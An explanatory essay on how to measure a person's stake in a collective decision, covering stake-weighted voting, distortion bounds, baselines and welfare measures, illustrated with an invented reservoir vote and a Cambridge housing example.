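# Measuring a person's stakes in a collective decision

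## What is a stake in a collective decision, and why measure it?

A collective decision is one that a group makes for all its members, or that someone makes on their behalf. For example, a town votes on a zoning rule, a parliament sets a tax, or a company's board closes a plant. Such decisions rarely matter equally to everyone they affect. A person's stake in a decision is how much she stands to gain or lose depending on which option is chosen. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and some hold that people with larger stakes should have more say. Applying either view requires a way to tell how much a decision affects someone.

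In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) simplify a dispute over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, into an example of what can go wrong when a referendum ignores stakes. Suppose that 10% of residents are renters who may lose their homes, and 90% are homeowners who worry about property values. Each renter gains 100 units if the proposal passes, and each homeowner gains 1 unit if it fails. The proposal loses by nine to one. In a town of 100 people, the homeowners gain 90 units in total, while the renters would have gained 1,000. The numbers are made up, but a minority with a great deal at stake will lose to a majority with hardly anything at stake whenever every vote counts the same and people vote for what is better for them.

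A stake has a size and a direction. The direction is towards the option that is better for the person. The renters' stake has size 100 and points towards building, while the homeowners' stake has size 1 and points against it.

### A valley and a reservoir

An invented case will help distinguish the measures. The residents of a valley must decide whether to build a reservoir, which would affect five people as follows.

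| Person | What the reservoir means for her or him | Assumed welfare effect, in years of healthy life |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, rich | Loses $200,000 on a holiday home | −0.2 |
| Ben, a poor tenant farmer | Loses $60,000 and his only trade | −3 |
| Carla | Gains secure water | +1 |
| Dev | Must leave ancestral land; compensation leaves him as well off as before | 0 |
| Elif, with 40 years to live | Faces a 1% chance of dying in a failure of the dam | −40, with probability 1% |

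The last column compares life with the reservoir to life without it. "No reservoir" is therefore the baseline, the situation we compare an option with to find the option's effect on someone. The figures are assumptions and do not follow from the dollar amounts. Ana's loss equals about ten weeks of healthy life. Ben loses less money, but his loss equals three years of healthy life because he also loses his livelihood.

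Strength of feeling is a poor guide to a person's stake. Ana may hate the project, write to the newspapers and hire a lawyer while Ben says little, but this is evidence about their temperaments and free time, not about who would lose more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, define stakes by how the options affect people's interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not as money or subjective preference alone. They add that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to warrant extra power. Still, feelings and interests are not fully separate. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base a person's stake on how many of her interests a decision affects, how much it affects them, and how important they are to her. On that account, Ben's lifelong attachment to farming enlarges his stake, though a burst of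 anger at a public meeting presumably would not.

Knowing more about dams doesn't give anyone a larger stake in this one either. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes because he thought they judge public questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because technical knowledge doesn't give experts a right to represent other people's interests or make them more inclined to advance those interests. An engineer may still influence the outcome by persuading her neighbours, but the power remains with them. Someone who cannot vote competently also keeps her stake. A child in the valley has decades of water supply at stake, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees exercise the power her stake warrants until she can do so herself.

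Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that one can often know roughly how large people's stakes are without knowing their direction. This is their answer to the objection that officials who could measure stakes well enough to weight votes by them could skip the vote and announce the best option. Anyone can see that the reservoir matters enormously to the families on the valley floor, but a vote is a way to find out whether a given family would rather keep the farm or take the money and go.

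### Who should have a say, and how much

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl strongly influenced the modern discussion. He thought the principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences. Three people in one city may have similar interests in its schools but different ones in its zoning, so the set of voters might have to change from one question to the next. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because those elections affected his country so much.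 The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives the vote to those whom the law binds, although Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

Ordinary elections avoid measuring stakes by letting people vote where they live. Residence serves as a proxy, an observable feature used in place of the stake itself. Goodin (2024) argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this once worked because neighbours tend to deal with one another more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and more predictably than strangers do. He thinks that trade, war and other actions with distant effects have since weakened the link between residence and stakes. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, weakens it further, because a company in one country can develop a system that people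 in many others will use or live alongside. Dahl's version of the principle of affected interests covered only governments, but most of the contributors whom Fung and Gray introduce extend it to other bodies, including companies.

Dahl's worry about taxpayers points to a second question, which is how much say each included person should have. The proportionality principle is the view that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. It also settles who is included, since everyone with a stake gets some power and no one else does. Under this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in general elections. They don't insist on exact proportionality, only that power rise with stakes.

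They defend the principle on grounds of equal respect, autonomy and better outcomes. The usual argument that equal respect requires equal votes assumes that people have similar stakes. Where stakes plainly differ, equal votes show little respect for the people with most to lose, because they subject them to the will of people whom the matter barely concerns. The argument from autonomy is that a person has more control over her life if she alone decides what concerns her alone and, by extension, if people with larger stakes in a shared matter have more power over it. Equal votes on everything might give everyone equal autonomy, but only a little. The argument from outcomes is that, under certain assumptions, including that people vote according to their own interests, a majority vote weighted by stakes ranks the options in the same order as a consistent standard of social good would.

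These grounds may not all call for the same measure. If proportional power is meant to give people control over their own lives, it is natural to measure how much the reservoir changes that control, and Dev has a large stake because he has to leave his land. If it is meant to do the most good, his stake depends on what counts as good for him, and by the welfare figures above it is zero.

### What a stake is for

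Writers who agree that stakes matter still give them different jobs, and each job asks something different of a measure.

The least demanding use is admission. If a decision affects a person's interests beyond some threshold, she receives one vote, equal to everyone else's. Fung and Gray describe this as one way to read the all-affected principle. The measure only needs to give a yes or no for each person, but the choice of measure can still determine who votes. If we measured only how well Dev's life goes, he would have no vote on the decision to move him.

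Goodin offers a defence of giving everyone an equal vote without measuring their stakes any further. Elected representatives handle a wide range of issues, some of which matter more to one voter and some to another, so everyone's stakes may be broadly equal overall. If they are, one vote each is about right. Because this defence depends on the range of issues, Goodin concedes that it might well fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a school board or a water board, and a vote on one reservoir is even narrower.

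Angell and Huseby go further and use stakes to set the weight of each vote. For each decision, a person's share of the voting weight would equal her share of the total effect on everyone. They imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail two to one, and everyone loses on the question that matters most to her. With weighted votes, all three pass if each person's stake in her own proposal exceeds the other two people's stakes combined.

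This use requires a ratio between people's stakes, such as how many times more the reservoir affects Ben than Ana. That is the most demanding form of interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another. If Ana, Ben and Carla were the only voters, the assumed welfare figures would give Ben about 71% of the weight, Carla 24% and Ana 5%. If the valley measured stakes in dollars instead, Ana would have more than three times Ben's weight. Asking people for their own figures will not settle the ratio because, as Goodin points out, anyone who expects more votes for a higher answer has a reason to exaggerate.

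Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, also object to official unequal weights as such, and Bengtson (2020) replies to them in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*. Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping the proportions without the weights by having each citizen consider everyone's claims before voting and give each claim importance in proportion to how much the decision affects the person making it. The ratios are still needed, but voters work them out in their own deliberation, so no authority has to publish them.

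Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, start instead from the ideal that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They object that extra votes for people with more material interests would violate this ideal. They propose giving each person the same total voting power, to divide among the issues that affect her according to her stake in each. Suppose the valley also has to vote on a school and a road. Ben might put nearly all his voting power on the reservoir, while Ana, with property and business in several places, would have to spread hers thinly. No one has to compare Ben's stakes with Ana's, because the scheme needs only each person's own ranking of issues, with a rough sense of the gaps between them if she wants to split her total finely.

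The scheme makes no allowance for one person having more at stake overall than another. If the valley's other votes also threatened Ben's living, he would have to spread across all of them the same total as a neighbour with a mild interest in each. Flanigan and colleagues reach a related result in a formal model where voters divide an allotment of voting power over several elections. Their limit on how badly each election can turn out loosens as voters' total stakes become less equal. So the scheme does not avoid comparing people's stakes. Using it means either assuming that everyone's total is the same or holding that differences in the totals should not count.

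Angell and Huseby illustrate the objection with two Europeans. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia, which gives them the same interest in its border rules. Because France is the more powerful state, Albert has already used more of his power over the world, so his Australian vote would have to count for less than Brita's, even though the rules matter just as much to his life. Angell and Huseby admit that the example is somewhat speculative, since Goodin and Tanasoca give no clear account of how to measure a state's power. The example is also a stronger objection to equalizing power across countries than to a shared budget of votes inside one valley.

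The two sides disagree less about the rich than they seem to. Goodin and Tanasoca fear that proportional votes would favour people like Ana. Angell and Huseby reply that the amount of money at stake doesn't necessarily reflect how strong the interest is, and that a small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may well have more at stake than a billionaire with a threatened investment. They grant that some rich people would still end up with more influence than some poor people, because they have many interests. How often that would happen depends on what the measure includes.

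### Kinds of measure

A welfare-based measure sizes a stake by how much the decision changes how well the person's life goes, as the years of healthy life do in the table. An interest-based measure depends on which of her interests the decision advances or sets back, how important they are, and how much it affects them, so Ben's trade can count as more than a source of income. An autonomy-based measure uses the change in her control over her own life, which covers her plans, her options, and her subjection to others. Dev's removal from his land shows up most clearly on this measure.

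Each of these also has to be measured at some point in time. An ex ante measure is based on the prospects a person faces when the group decides, which for Elif means a 1% risk of death. An ex post measure is based on what happens to the person in each outcome, or in the one that occurs. Elif loses nothing if the dam holds and 40 years of life if it fails.

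## How can the size of a stake be put into a number?

### Two options

When there are only two options, x and y, a person's stake is the gap between how well she fares under one and how well she fares under the other. Let I(x) and I(y) be the levels of her interests under each option, and let f be a function that converts these levels into the values the group wants to add up. Her stake is then the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that votes weighted by these stakes select the option that is better overall. If f leaves the levels unchanged, a gain counts the same whoever receives it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead use prioritarian weighting, in which a gain counts for more the worse off the person is. Their f is therefore concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as the level of interests increases.

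The theorem is that if each person's vote on x against y has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, and everyone votes for the option that better serves her own interests, then weighted majority voting ranks the options by the sum of f(I) over all voters.

To prove this, split the voters into those who do better under x and those who do better under y. Option x wins if

(sum of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) over those who do better under x) > (sum of f(I(y)) − f(I(x)) over those who do better under y).

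Now subtract the right-hand side from both sides. Its terms change sign and join the terms on the left, so the condition becomes

(sum of f(I(x)) over everyone) > (sum of f(I(y)) over everyone).

Anyone who does equally well under both options has zero weight and adds the same amount to both sums. The proof works for any f that rises with the level of a person's interests, whether or not f is concave.

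In the Cambridge housing example, ten renters each have 100 units at stake and ninety homeowners each have 1. If f leaves the levels unchanged, the renters' votes weigh 10 × 100 = 1,000 and the homeowners' votes weigh 90 × 1 = 90. The proposal, which lost by ninety to ten under equal votes, now wins by 1,000 to 90. The margin of 910 equals the gain in total welfare from passing the proposal. The outcome doesn't depend on the exact figure of 100, since the renters win whenever each has more than 9 units at stake.

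The theorem needs a common scale. If someone multiplied all of one renter's figures by ten, her preferences would look the same but her vote would weigh ten times as much. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a preprint that weights people's authorization of a decision by their stakes, makes the same point about subjective utility scales, since rescaling them can change the ratios between people. The theorem applies to numbers that are already comparable and doesn't provide a way to obtain them.

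The condition that people vote for their own interests can be relaxed somewhat. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that some people will also care about the social good, and argue that this strengthens the weighted majority for the better option. This holds if these voters judge the social good correctly, because their votes can then only move weight from the worse option to the better one. But if the renters wrongly believed that taller buildings would ruin their neighbours, and voted no for their neighbours' sake, the weights would magnify the mistake.

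### Size without direction

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that the theorem doesn't make the vote redundant, because its weights record only the size of each stake. If ten families on the valley floor each have about five years of healthy life at stake, and an official doesn't know which of them would rather stay, the total effect on them could be anything from a loss of 50 years to a gain of 50.

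In *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, a 2015 draft of an article that appeared in 2018, Azrieli assumes that the official knows even less. She knows only the average size of each person's stake if that person turns out to prefer option A, and the average if they turn out to prefer B. If people's preferences are independent, the rule with the highest expected welfare chooses A when the average stakes of A's supporters add up to more than those of its opponents. If each person's two averages are the same, the rule is majority voting with each vote weighted by the person's average stake.

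The averages may well differ, and then one number per person is not enough. A family attached to its farm might lose six years from the reservoir, while one that was already thinking of leaving might gain two. If the official cannot tell which kind of family she is dealing with, she should count its vote as six if it opposes the reservoir and as two if it supports it. She still has to hold the vote, but the size of a stake is not as separate from its direction as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply suggests.

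Azrieli also calculates how much expected welfare equal votes lose, by comparing the best rule that treats all voters alike with the best rule of any kind. Suppose Ben, Carla and Ana have stakes of 3, 1 and 0.2 years, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a project. Under weighted votes, the chosen option is better than the rejected one by 3 years on average. Under equal votes the average is 2.1 years, so 30% of the benefit is lost. If all three had 1.4 years at stake, equal votes would lose nothing.

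Azrieli finds that the cost rises with the inequality of stakes and falls when a landslide is likely, if everyone has the same probability of preferring A and the expected size of a stake doesn't depend on which option the person prefers. When the probabilities differ between people, more inequality doesn't necessarily raise the cost. Azrieli interprets a stake as willingness to pay, which would give Ana a great deal of weight in a valley where she is rich and Ben is poor.

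In the three-person case, Ben's 3 years exceed the other two stakes combined, so he always decides the weighted vote. Carla has 24% of the weight but no power, if power means the ability to change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a similar example, in which a voter with one vote faces three others with two votes each and can never change the result. They conclude that the theorem supports making voting weights proportional to stakes, but not power in this stricter sense. Weight and power differ little in large electorates. In a small group, however, the rule that does the most good can leave people with real stakes powerless, which is hard to reconcile with the arguments from respect and autonomy.

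### Three or more options

Suppose now that the valley can get its water from a pipeline, from wells or from the reservoir. Three groups of equal size have the following invented welfare levels, each measured from the group's worst option.

| Group | Pipeline | Wells | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Townspeople | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Hill villagers | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 4 |

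With equal votes, the pipeline beats the wells by two groups to one, the wells beat the reservoir by two to one, and the reservoir beats the pipeline by two to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013), a thesis on weighted majority voting, describes the same pattern in an imagined French presidential election with three candidates.

The circle disappears if the valley weights each vote by the voter's stake in the pair being compared. The pipeline beats the wells by 10 to 4, the wells beat the reservoir by 5 to 3, and the pipeline beats the reservoir by 10 to 2. The majority that preferred the reservoir to the pipeline consisted of two groups that each had only 1 unit at stake. This method can never produce a circle, because the option with the higher total in the bottom row always wins the pair.

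The farmers have 8 units at stake between the pipeline and the wells, but only 2 between the wells and the reservoir. Because of cases like this, Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options. If someone cares a great deal about A against B and is almost indifferent between B and C, they argue, it would be strange to say that she has a medium stake in A, B and C. A medium stake would give her too little weight in the choice between A and B and too much in the choice between B and C. They admit that breaking a decision into pairs may be difficult or tedious. Three options make three pairs, but ten make 45, and each pair needs its own set of weights.

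Flanigan and colleagues use a simpler model, in which each voter ranks all the options once and has a single weight for the whole election. They think officials can judge roughly how much more a decision affects one person than another, even when they couldn't find out how each person values every option. A stakes function turns a voter's utilities, one for each option, into that weight. They mainly use three functions. *Range* is the voter's highest utility minus her lowest, *max* is her highest utility, and *sum* is the total of her utilities. They later add a fourth, the highest utility minus the average of the others.

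Two voters choosing among three options show how the functions differ. One has utilities (1, 1, 0), so she is equally happy with either of the first two options and only wants to avoid the third. The other has utilities (1, 0, 0), so she values only her favourite.

| Stakes function | Voter with (1, 1, 0) | Voter with (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Max | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 |
| Highest minus average of the others | 1/2 | 1 |

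Sum gives the voter with two acceptable options twice the weight of the other voter, while the function in the bottom row gives her half the weight. Neither is right in every case. If the real contest is between the first two options, she has nothing at stake and the other voter has 1 unit, and the reverse is true if it is between the last two. Any single number has to average over these contests somehow. The function in the bottom row does this by assuming that a voter has no idea how others will vote and therefore expects, if her favourite loses, to get one of the remaining options at random.

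The functions also differ in whether they depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to every utility changes the lists to (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The gaps between options stay the same, as do range and the bottom row, but max rises to 2 for both voters and sum rises to 5 and 4. Weighting votes by max can therefore select the option with less total utility, even when there are only two options. Suppose one voter values them at 10 and 9, and another at 0 and 9. Under max, their votes weigh 10 and 9, so the first option wins with a total utility of 10, although the second has a total of 18. Under range, the votes weigh 1 and 9, so the second option wins, as it must by Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem.

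### How much a single number can achieve

Computer scientists measure the damage from missing information by a voting rule's distortion. This is the largest possible ratio, across all utilities the voters could have, of the best option's total utility to the winner's. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always selects the best option. In the housing example with equal votes, the ratio is 1,000 to 90, or about 11. If each renter had a million units at stake, the ballots would be the same but the ratio would be over 100,000. Every deterministic voting rule (one without a lottery) that uses only rankings therefore has unbounded distortion.

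Weighting votes by stakes reduces the distortion to a finite number, but Flanigan and colleagues show that with m options no deterministic rule can have a distortion below m − 1, whichever stakes function supplies the weights. Their proof can be illustrated with four options and 300 voters. Three of the options are each the favourite of 100 voters, and all 300 voters rank the fourth option second. If every voter values her second choice as highly as her first, the fourth option is worth 300 and each of the others 100. If every voter cares only about her first choice, the fourth option is worth nothing. The ballots are identical in both cases, and within each case all voters have the same stake, so weighting changes nothing. A rule that selects the fourth option risks an infinite ratio, while one that selects any other option risks a ratio of 3, which is m − 1.

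Plurality, under which voters name only their favourite and the option with the most votes wins, comes very close to this limit. Suppose each vote is weighted by max, the voter's highest utility, and the weights add up to T. The winner must have a weight of at least T/m, since m options share the votes. Each person who voted for it gets her highest utility from it, so its total utility is also at least T/m. No option has a total utility above T, because nobody gets more than her highest utility. The distortion is therefore at most m, and Flanigan and colleagues show that the same bound holds for range. For the function in the bottom row of the table, they prove only a weaker bound, m².

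Accounting for stakes does not improve the worst case for most other familiar rules. If a rule can elect an option that is nobody's first choice, its distortion remains unbounded under every stakes function, since the voters may care only about their first choices. This result favors plurality, which is odd because many people consider plurality a bad rule for ignoring everything below the top of each ballot. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too pessimistic about the other rules, which may usually elect an option that many voters rank first. A rule that includes a lottery can do better, with a distortion that grows only with the square root of m.

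Nobody will know stakes exactly, so the effect of errors matters in practice. If officials overestimate some people's stakes relative to others' by up to a factor of d, the worst-case distortion grows by at most a factor of d, whether stakes are measured by range, max or sum. For plurality weighted by max or range, the worst-case distortion is at most d × m. In the housing example, officials could underestimate the renters' stakes elevenfold relative to the homeowners', and the proposal would still pass, by about 91 to 90.

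Flanigan and colleagues state this result as if it held for each election separately, but their proof covers only the worst case over all elections, and the stronger claim is false. Suppose that 51 voters have utilities (1, 0, 0) and 50 voters have (0.9, 1, 0). Everyone has a stake of 1 by range, so the first option wins, with a total utility of 96 against 50 for the second. Now overestimate the second group's stakes by 3%. Their votes weigh 51.5 against 51, the second option wins, and the ratio rises from 1 to 1.92. Small errors are safe when the weighted vote is lopsided, as it is in Cambridge, but they can do serious harm in a close contest. The work also remains a preprint. An April 2026 copy of Bailey Flanigan's *Publications* page lists it under the new title *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Outcomes*, with no journal or conference for the present version.

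All these bounds assume that voters rank the options honestly, that utilities are comparable between people, and that the aim is the largest total. They also depend on where the utility scale starts, because distortion is a ratio. If each of the hundred Cambridge residents had another 1,000 units whichever way the vote went, the ratio under equal votes would fall from 11 to about 1.01, although rejecting the proposal would still lower total utility by 910 units. The figures of m − 1 and m rely on a zero point at which an option is worth nothing to anyone. These figures are more useful for comparing voting rules than for forecasting how much welfare a town would lose.

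Worst cases also don't show how often a rule goes wrong. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne, Procaccia and colleagues, 2023) instead studies expected distortion, with utilities drawn from a probability distribution, and looks for rules that perform well even when that distribution is unknown. The worst case itself improves if voters care about one another. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) shows that if every voter gives at least some weight to the common good when ranking the options, the distortion of some rules no longer grows with the number of options. A town that cannot measure stakes might therefore benefit from having its residents deliberate before they vote, if deliberation leads them to give more weight to the common good.

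### Compared with what?

A stake is a difference, so its size depends on the baseline. To measure how much the reservoir affects Ben, the tenant farmer, we could compare his life if the reservoir is built to his life today, which makes the status quo the baseline. We could also compare it to his life under the valley's next-best option, which is rejecting the reservoir if there are only two options, or to what he is owed by law or as a matter of justice.

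If Ben has a secure tenancy, he loses three years of healthy life to the reservoir on all three baselines, because he farms today, would go on farming without the reservoir, and has a right to do so.

Now suppose Ben's lease ends next year and the landlord will not renew it. Without the reservoir, he will still lose the farm and his trade, but a little later. Assume this would leave him 2.8 years worse off than he is today, compared with 3 years if the reservoir goes ahead.

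| Baseline | Ben's stake, secure tenancy | Ben's stake, lease about to end |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo: his life today | 3 | 3 |
| Next-best option: no reservoir | 3 | 0.2 |
| What he is owed, if he has a right to renewal | 3 | 3 |
| What he is owed, if he has a right only to the rest of the lease | 3 | 0.2 |

The choice of how to measure stakes can decide the vote. In a stake-weighted vote among only Ana, Ben and Carla, Ana and Ben oppose the reservoir and Carla supports it. Ana's stake is 0.2 and Carla's is 1. If Ben's stake is measured as 3, the reservoir loses by 3.2 to 1. If it is measured as 0.2, the reservoir wins by 1 to 0.4.

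When votes between two options are weighted, Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires stakes to be measured against the next-best option. Each person's weight must be the difference between their outcomes under the two options on the ballot, which is 0.2 for Ben. Rejecting the reservoir would give him only a few more months on his farm, and Carla would lose a full year of healthy life. Measuring Ben's stake from his life today would include a loss that he will suffer even if the valley votes no.

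The other baselines still have some merit. Suppose the landlord is the valley council, which also wants the reservoir. It could cut its tenants' measured stakes from 3 to 0.2, and their voting weight with them, by giving them notice before the vote. *The Axiom of Consent* lists this sort of difficulty, noting that stakes can be endogenous to the decision, meaning that the decision process itself helps determine them. A baseline of what people are owed would block the manoeuvre if the tenants had a right to renewal. It would also give no stake to a farmer who would lose only water he has been taking illegally.

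A better remedy for Ben, however, may be to add a third option to the ballot, in which the valley rejects the reservoir and renews the leases. Ben then has 3 years at stake between renewal and the reservoir, 2.8 between renewal and simply rejecting the reservoir, and still 0.2 between simple rejection and the reservoir. His claim to the farm now carries weight because the vote can renew the leases. Pairwise measurement removes the need for a separate baseline, but it makes everyone's stakes depend on which options reach the ballot, which gives whoever draws up the list power that the weights don't measure.

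*The Axiom of Consent* recommends treating stakes as declared inputs and showing how they, and the result, change under different plausible scales. The same test works for baselines. With Ana at 0.2 and Carla at 1, the reservoir fails if Ben's stake is above 0.8 and passes if it is below. The valley's residents need to know whether Ben would keep the farm if the reservoir were never built, but not whether losing it would set him back two years or three.

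## What does a welfare-based measure count?

The welfare figures for the valley have so far been assumptions. To replace them with estimates, its residents would have to agree on what makes a person's life go better or worse, then find a way to measure it that works for people as different as Ana and Ben.

### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) classes wealth as valuable only as a means to something else, so Ana's $200,000 and Ben's $60,000 are evidence about their welfare, not amounts of it. Philosophers usually divide accounts of welfare into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* surveys them and their difficulties.

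Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure mainly by how long it lasted and how intense it was. On this view, Ben's stake would be the extra misery of the years after he loses the farm, less any relief at not having to worry about the harvest. Dev's grief at leaving his land would count in full, but so would any pleasure he takes in a warmer house, and his stake would be zero only if the two cancelled out.

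Robert Nozick objected to hedonism with a thought experiment about a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. Suppose the valley compensated Dev by connecting him to one, so that he believed for the rest of his life that he was still on his ancestors' land. A hedonist would have to say that Dev had lost nothing, which many people find hard to accept. Hedonists can reply that such intuitions are unreliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing their view because of this one example.

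Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Dev wants to live on the land, not to have the impression that he does, so the machine would leave his desire unfulfilled. But counting fulfilled desires gives odd results. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning. If the supply is free and endless, an addict fulfils one more strong desire every day, yet few people would call this a benefit. Most desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and many count only what the person would want if she were well informed. Ben's wish to keep farming meets both conditions, and his stake is large because many of his other plans depend on it.

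On an objective-list account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists commonly include friendship, knowledge and accomplishment. Ben would lose the chance to use a skill that took him decades to acquire, and Dev would lose his ties to a place and a community. Critics call such lists elitist because they can imply that something is good for a person who has no use for it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid account, on which the listed items benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

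These accounts may have the same implications for Ben, but they will often differ on what it takes to compensate Dev. A larger house and a few good years might restore the balance of his pleasures and pains, but if welfare depends on satisfying desires, and his strongest desire is to die where his grandparents died, there may be no house that makes up for leaving. The assumption that compensation leaves him as well off as before therefore means something different on each account, and on some it is very demanding.

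### From welfare to a number

Officials can estimate Ana's and Ben's losses with several measures. To compare the measures, suppose that without the losses, Ana could expect an income of $500,000 a year over the next ten years and Ben $15,000. Losing her holiday home costs Ana the equivalent of $20,000 a year over that period. Ben will earn $9,000 a year in a job he dislikes, $6,000 less than he earns now. Six dollars earned in that job are worth as much to him as five earned on the farm.

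**Willingness to pay and willingness to accept.** An interviewer asks for the most a person would pay to prevent a loss, or the least she would accept to put up with it. Economists can also infer these amounts from what people buy and sell. Ana would pay up to $200,000 to stop the reservoir, and would accept the same sum for the house. Ben would need $18,000 a year off the farm to make up for $15,000 a year on it. That is $9,000 a year more than he will earn, so he would accept $90,000 over the ten years. But he has only $10,000 in savings and cannot borrow more, so he can pay no more than that. Ana's loss is larger than Ben's on both measures, but the gap is much wider for willingness to pay because it depends on what people can afford.

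A person's **equivalent income** is the income at which she would be just as satisfied as she is now if the rest of her life were at some reference level, such as good health and work in her own trade. Researchers compute it from her answers about how much income she would give up to reach that level. Ben is already at the reference level today, so his equivalent income is his actual income, $15,000. After the reservoir he earns $9,000, which is worth only $7,500 to him in farm income. His equivalent income falls by half, or by $75,000 over ten years. The measure counts the loss of his trade as well as the loss of his pay. But someone has to choose the reference level, and two people at that level with the same income count as equally well off even if one of them is miserable.

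**Quality-adjusted life-years** count a year in full health as 1, death as 0, and a year in poorer health as something in between. One way to find the weight for a condition is to ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. If people answer seven, the weight is 0.7. Suppose losing the farm makes Ben depressed and lowers the weight of each of his next ten years from 0.9 to 0.8. He loses one quality-adjusted life-year, and Ana, whose health doesn't change, loses none. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference website, describes these units as rough measures of health that people often use as indicators of welfare. They leave out any part of Ben's loss that doesn't make him ill. They can also undervalue a life. If Elif had a chronic condition with a weight of 0.7, her death would count as a loss of 28 quality-adjusted life-years instead of 40, even though she would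 lose all her remaining life. The valley's own figures use a broader unit that expresses every kind of loss as an equally bad loss of healthy life.

**Life-satisfaction years.** The interviewer asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. One point for one person for one year is one unit. If Ben's answer drops from 6 to 4.5 for ten years, he loses 15 units. If Ana's drops from 8 to 7.5 for two years, she loses 1. The Happier Lives Institute argues in a working paper that life-satisfaction theories amount to a kind of desire theory, concerned with desires about one's life as a whole. If so, the measure suits someone who holds that theory better than it suits a hedonist, who would rather know how Ben feels from hour to hour. The measure is also awkward to apply to death, because the loss depends on which score counts as no better than no life. If Elif would have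 reported 7 for the next 40 years, she loses 280 units by dying if that score is 0, but only 200 if it is 2.

| Measure | Ana's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Willingness to accept | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| Equivalent income, over ten years | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Quality-adjusted life-years | 0 | 1 |
| Life-satisfaction years | 1 | 15 |

Every measure in dollars ranks Ana first, and the other two measures rank Ben first. The valley would need the dollar figures to work out compensation, but they measure stakes only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, find this assumption in a standard test from welfare economics, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They argue that the test in effect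 compares one person's welfare with another's, though it seems to avoid doing so, because it relies on the highly implausible assumption that an extra dollar does as much for a rich person as for a poor one.

Suppose instead that a given percentage change in income has the same effect on anyone's welfare. A stake is then the logarithm of the ratio between a person's equivalent income before and after. For Ben this is ln(15,000/7,500), or about 0.69, and for Ana it is ln(500,000/480,000), or about 0.04. Ben's stake is about 17 times as large as Ana's, close to the ratio of 15 in the valley's assumed figures. The order reverses because the first calculation assumes that an extra dollar adds the same amount of welfare for everyone, while this one assumes that it adds less as income rises.

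### Comparing one person with another

Using the logarithm also involves an assumption about how Ana's welfare compares with Ben's. The life-satisfaction figures rely on a similar assumption, since one of Ben's points on the scale might be worth two of Ana's. Comparing welfare between people requires some reason to think that the units match.

Welfare comparisons can be of levels or of units. To say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave is to compare levels. Greaves and Lederman add that the gap between them was larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child, which compares units, or gains and losses. Stakes are differences in welfare, so measuring them requires comparing units but not levels. The valley's residents can know that Ben would lose more than Ana without knowing which of them has the better life.

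In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins persuaded many economists that comparisons of welfare between people did not belong in economics, because no one can see into another person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* grants that comparisons are harder to justify if welfare consists of private feelings. Greaves and Lederman are more optimistic about comparisons under hedonism, because similar brain states could make it true that two people feel the same. These positions are compatible, since there may be a fact about whose grief is worse even if officials have no good way to discover it.

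Desire theorists have a deeper problem. Ana and Ben each rank all possible outcomes by preference, but nothing in the two rankings connects a place in Ana's with a place in Ben's. The economist John Harsanyi hoped to connect them through extended preferences, which rank whole positions. For example, someone might prefer being Ana, with Ana's tastes but without the holiday home, to being Ben, with Ben's tastes but without the farm. Such a ranking compares levels of welfare directly, and if it also covers gambles between positions, it compares gains and losses.

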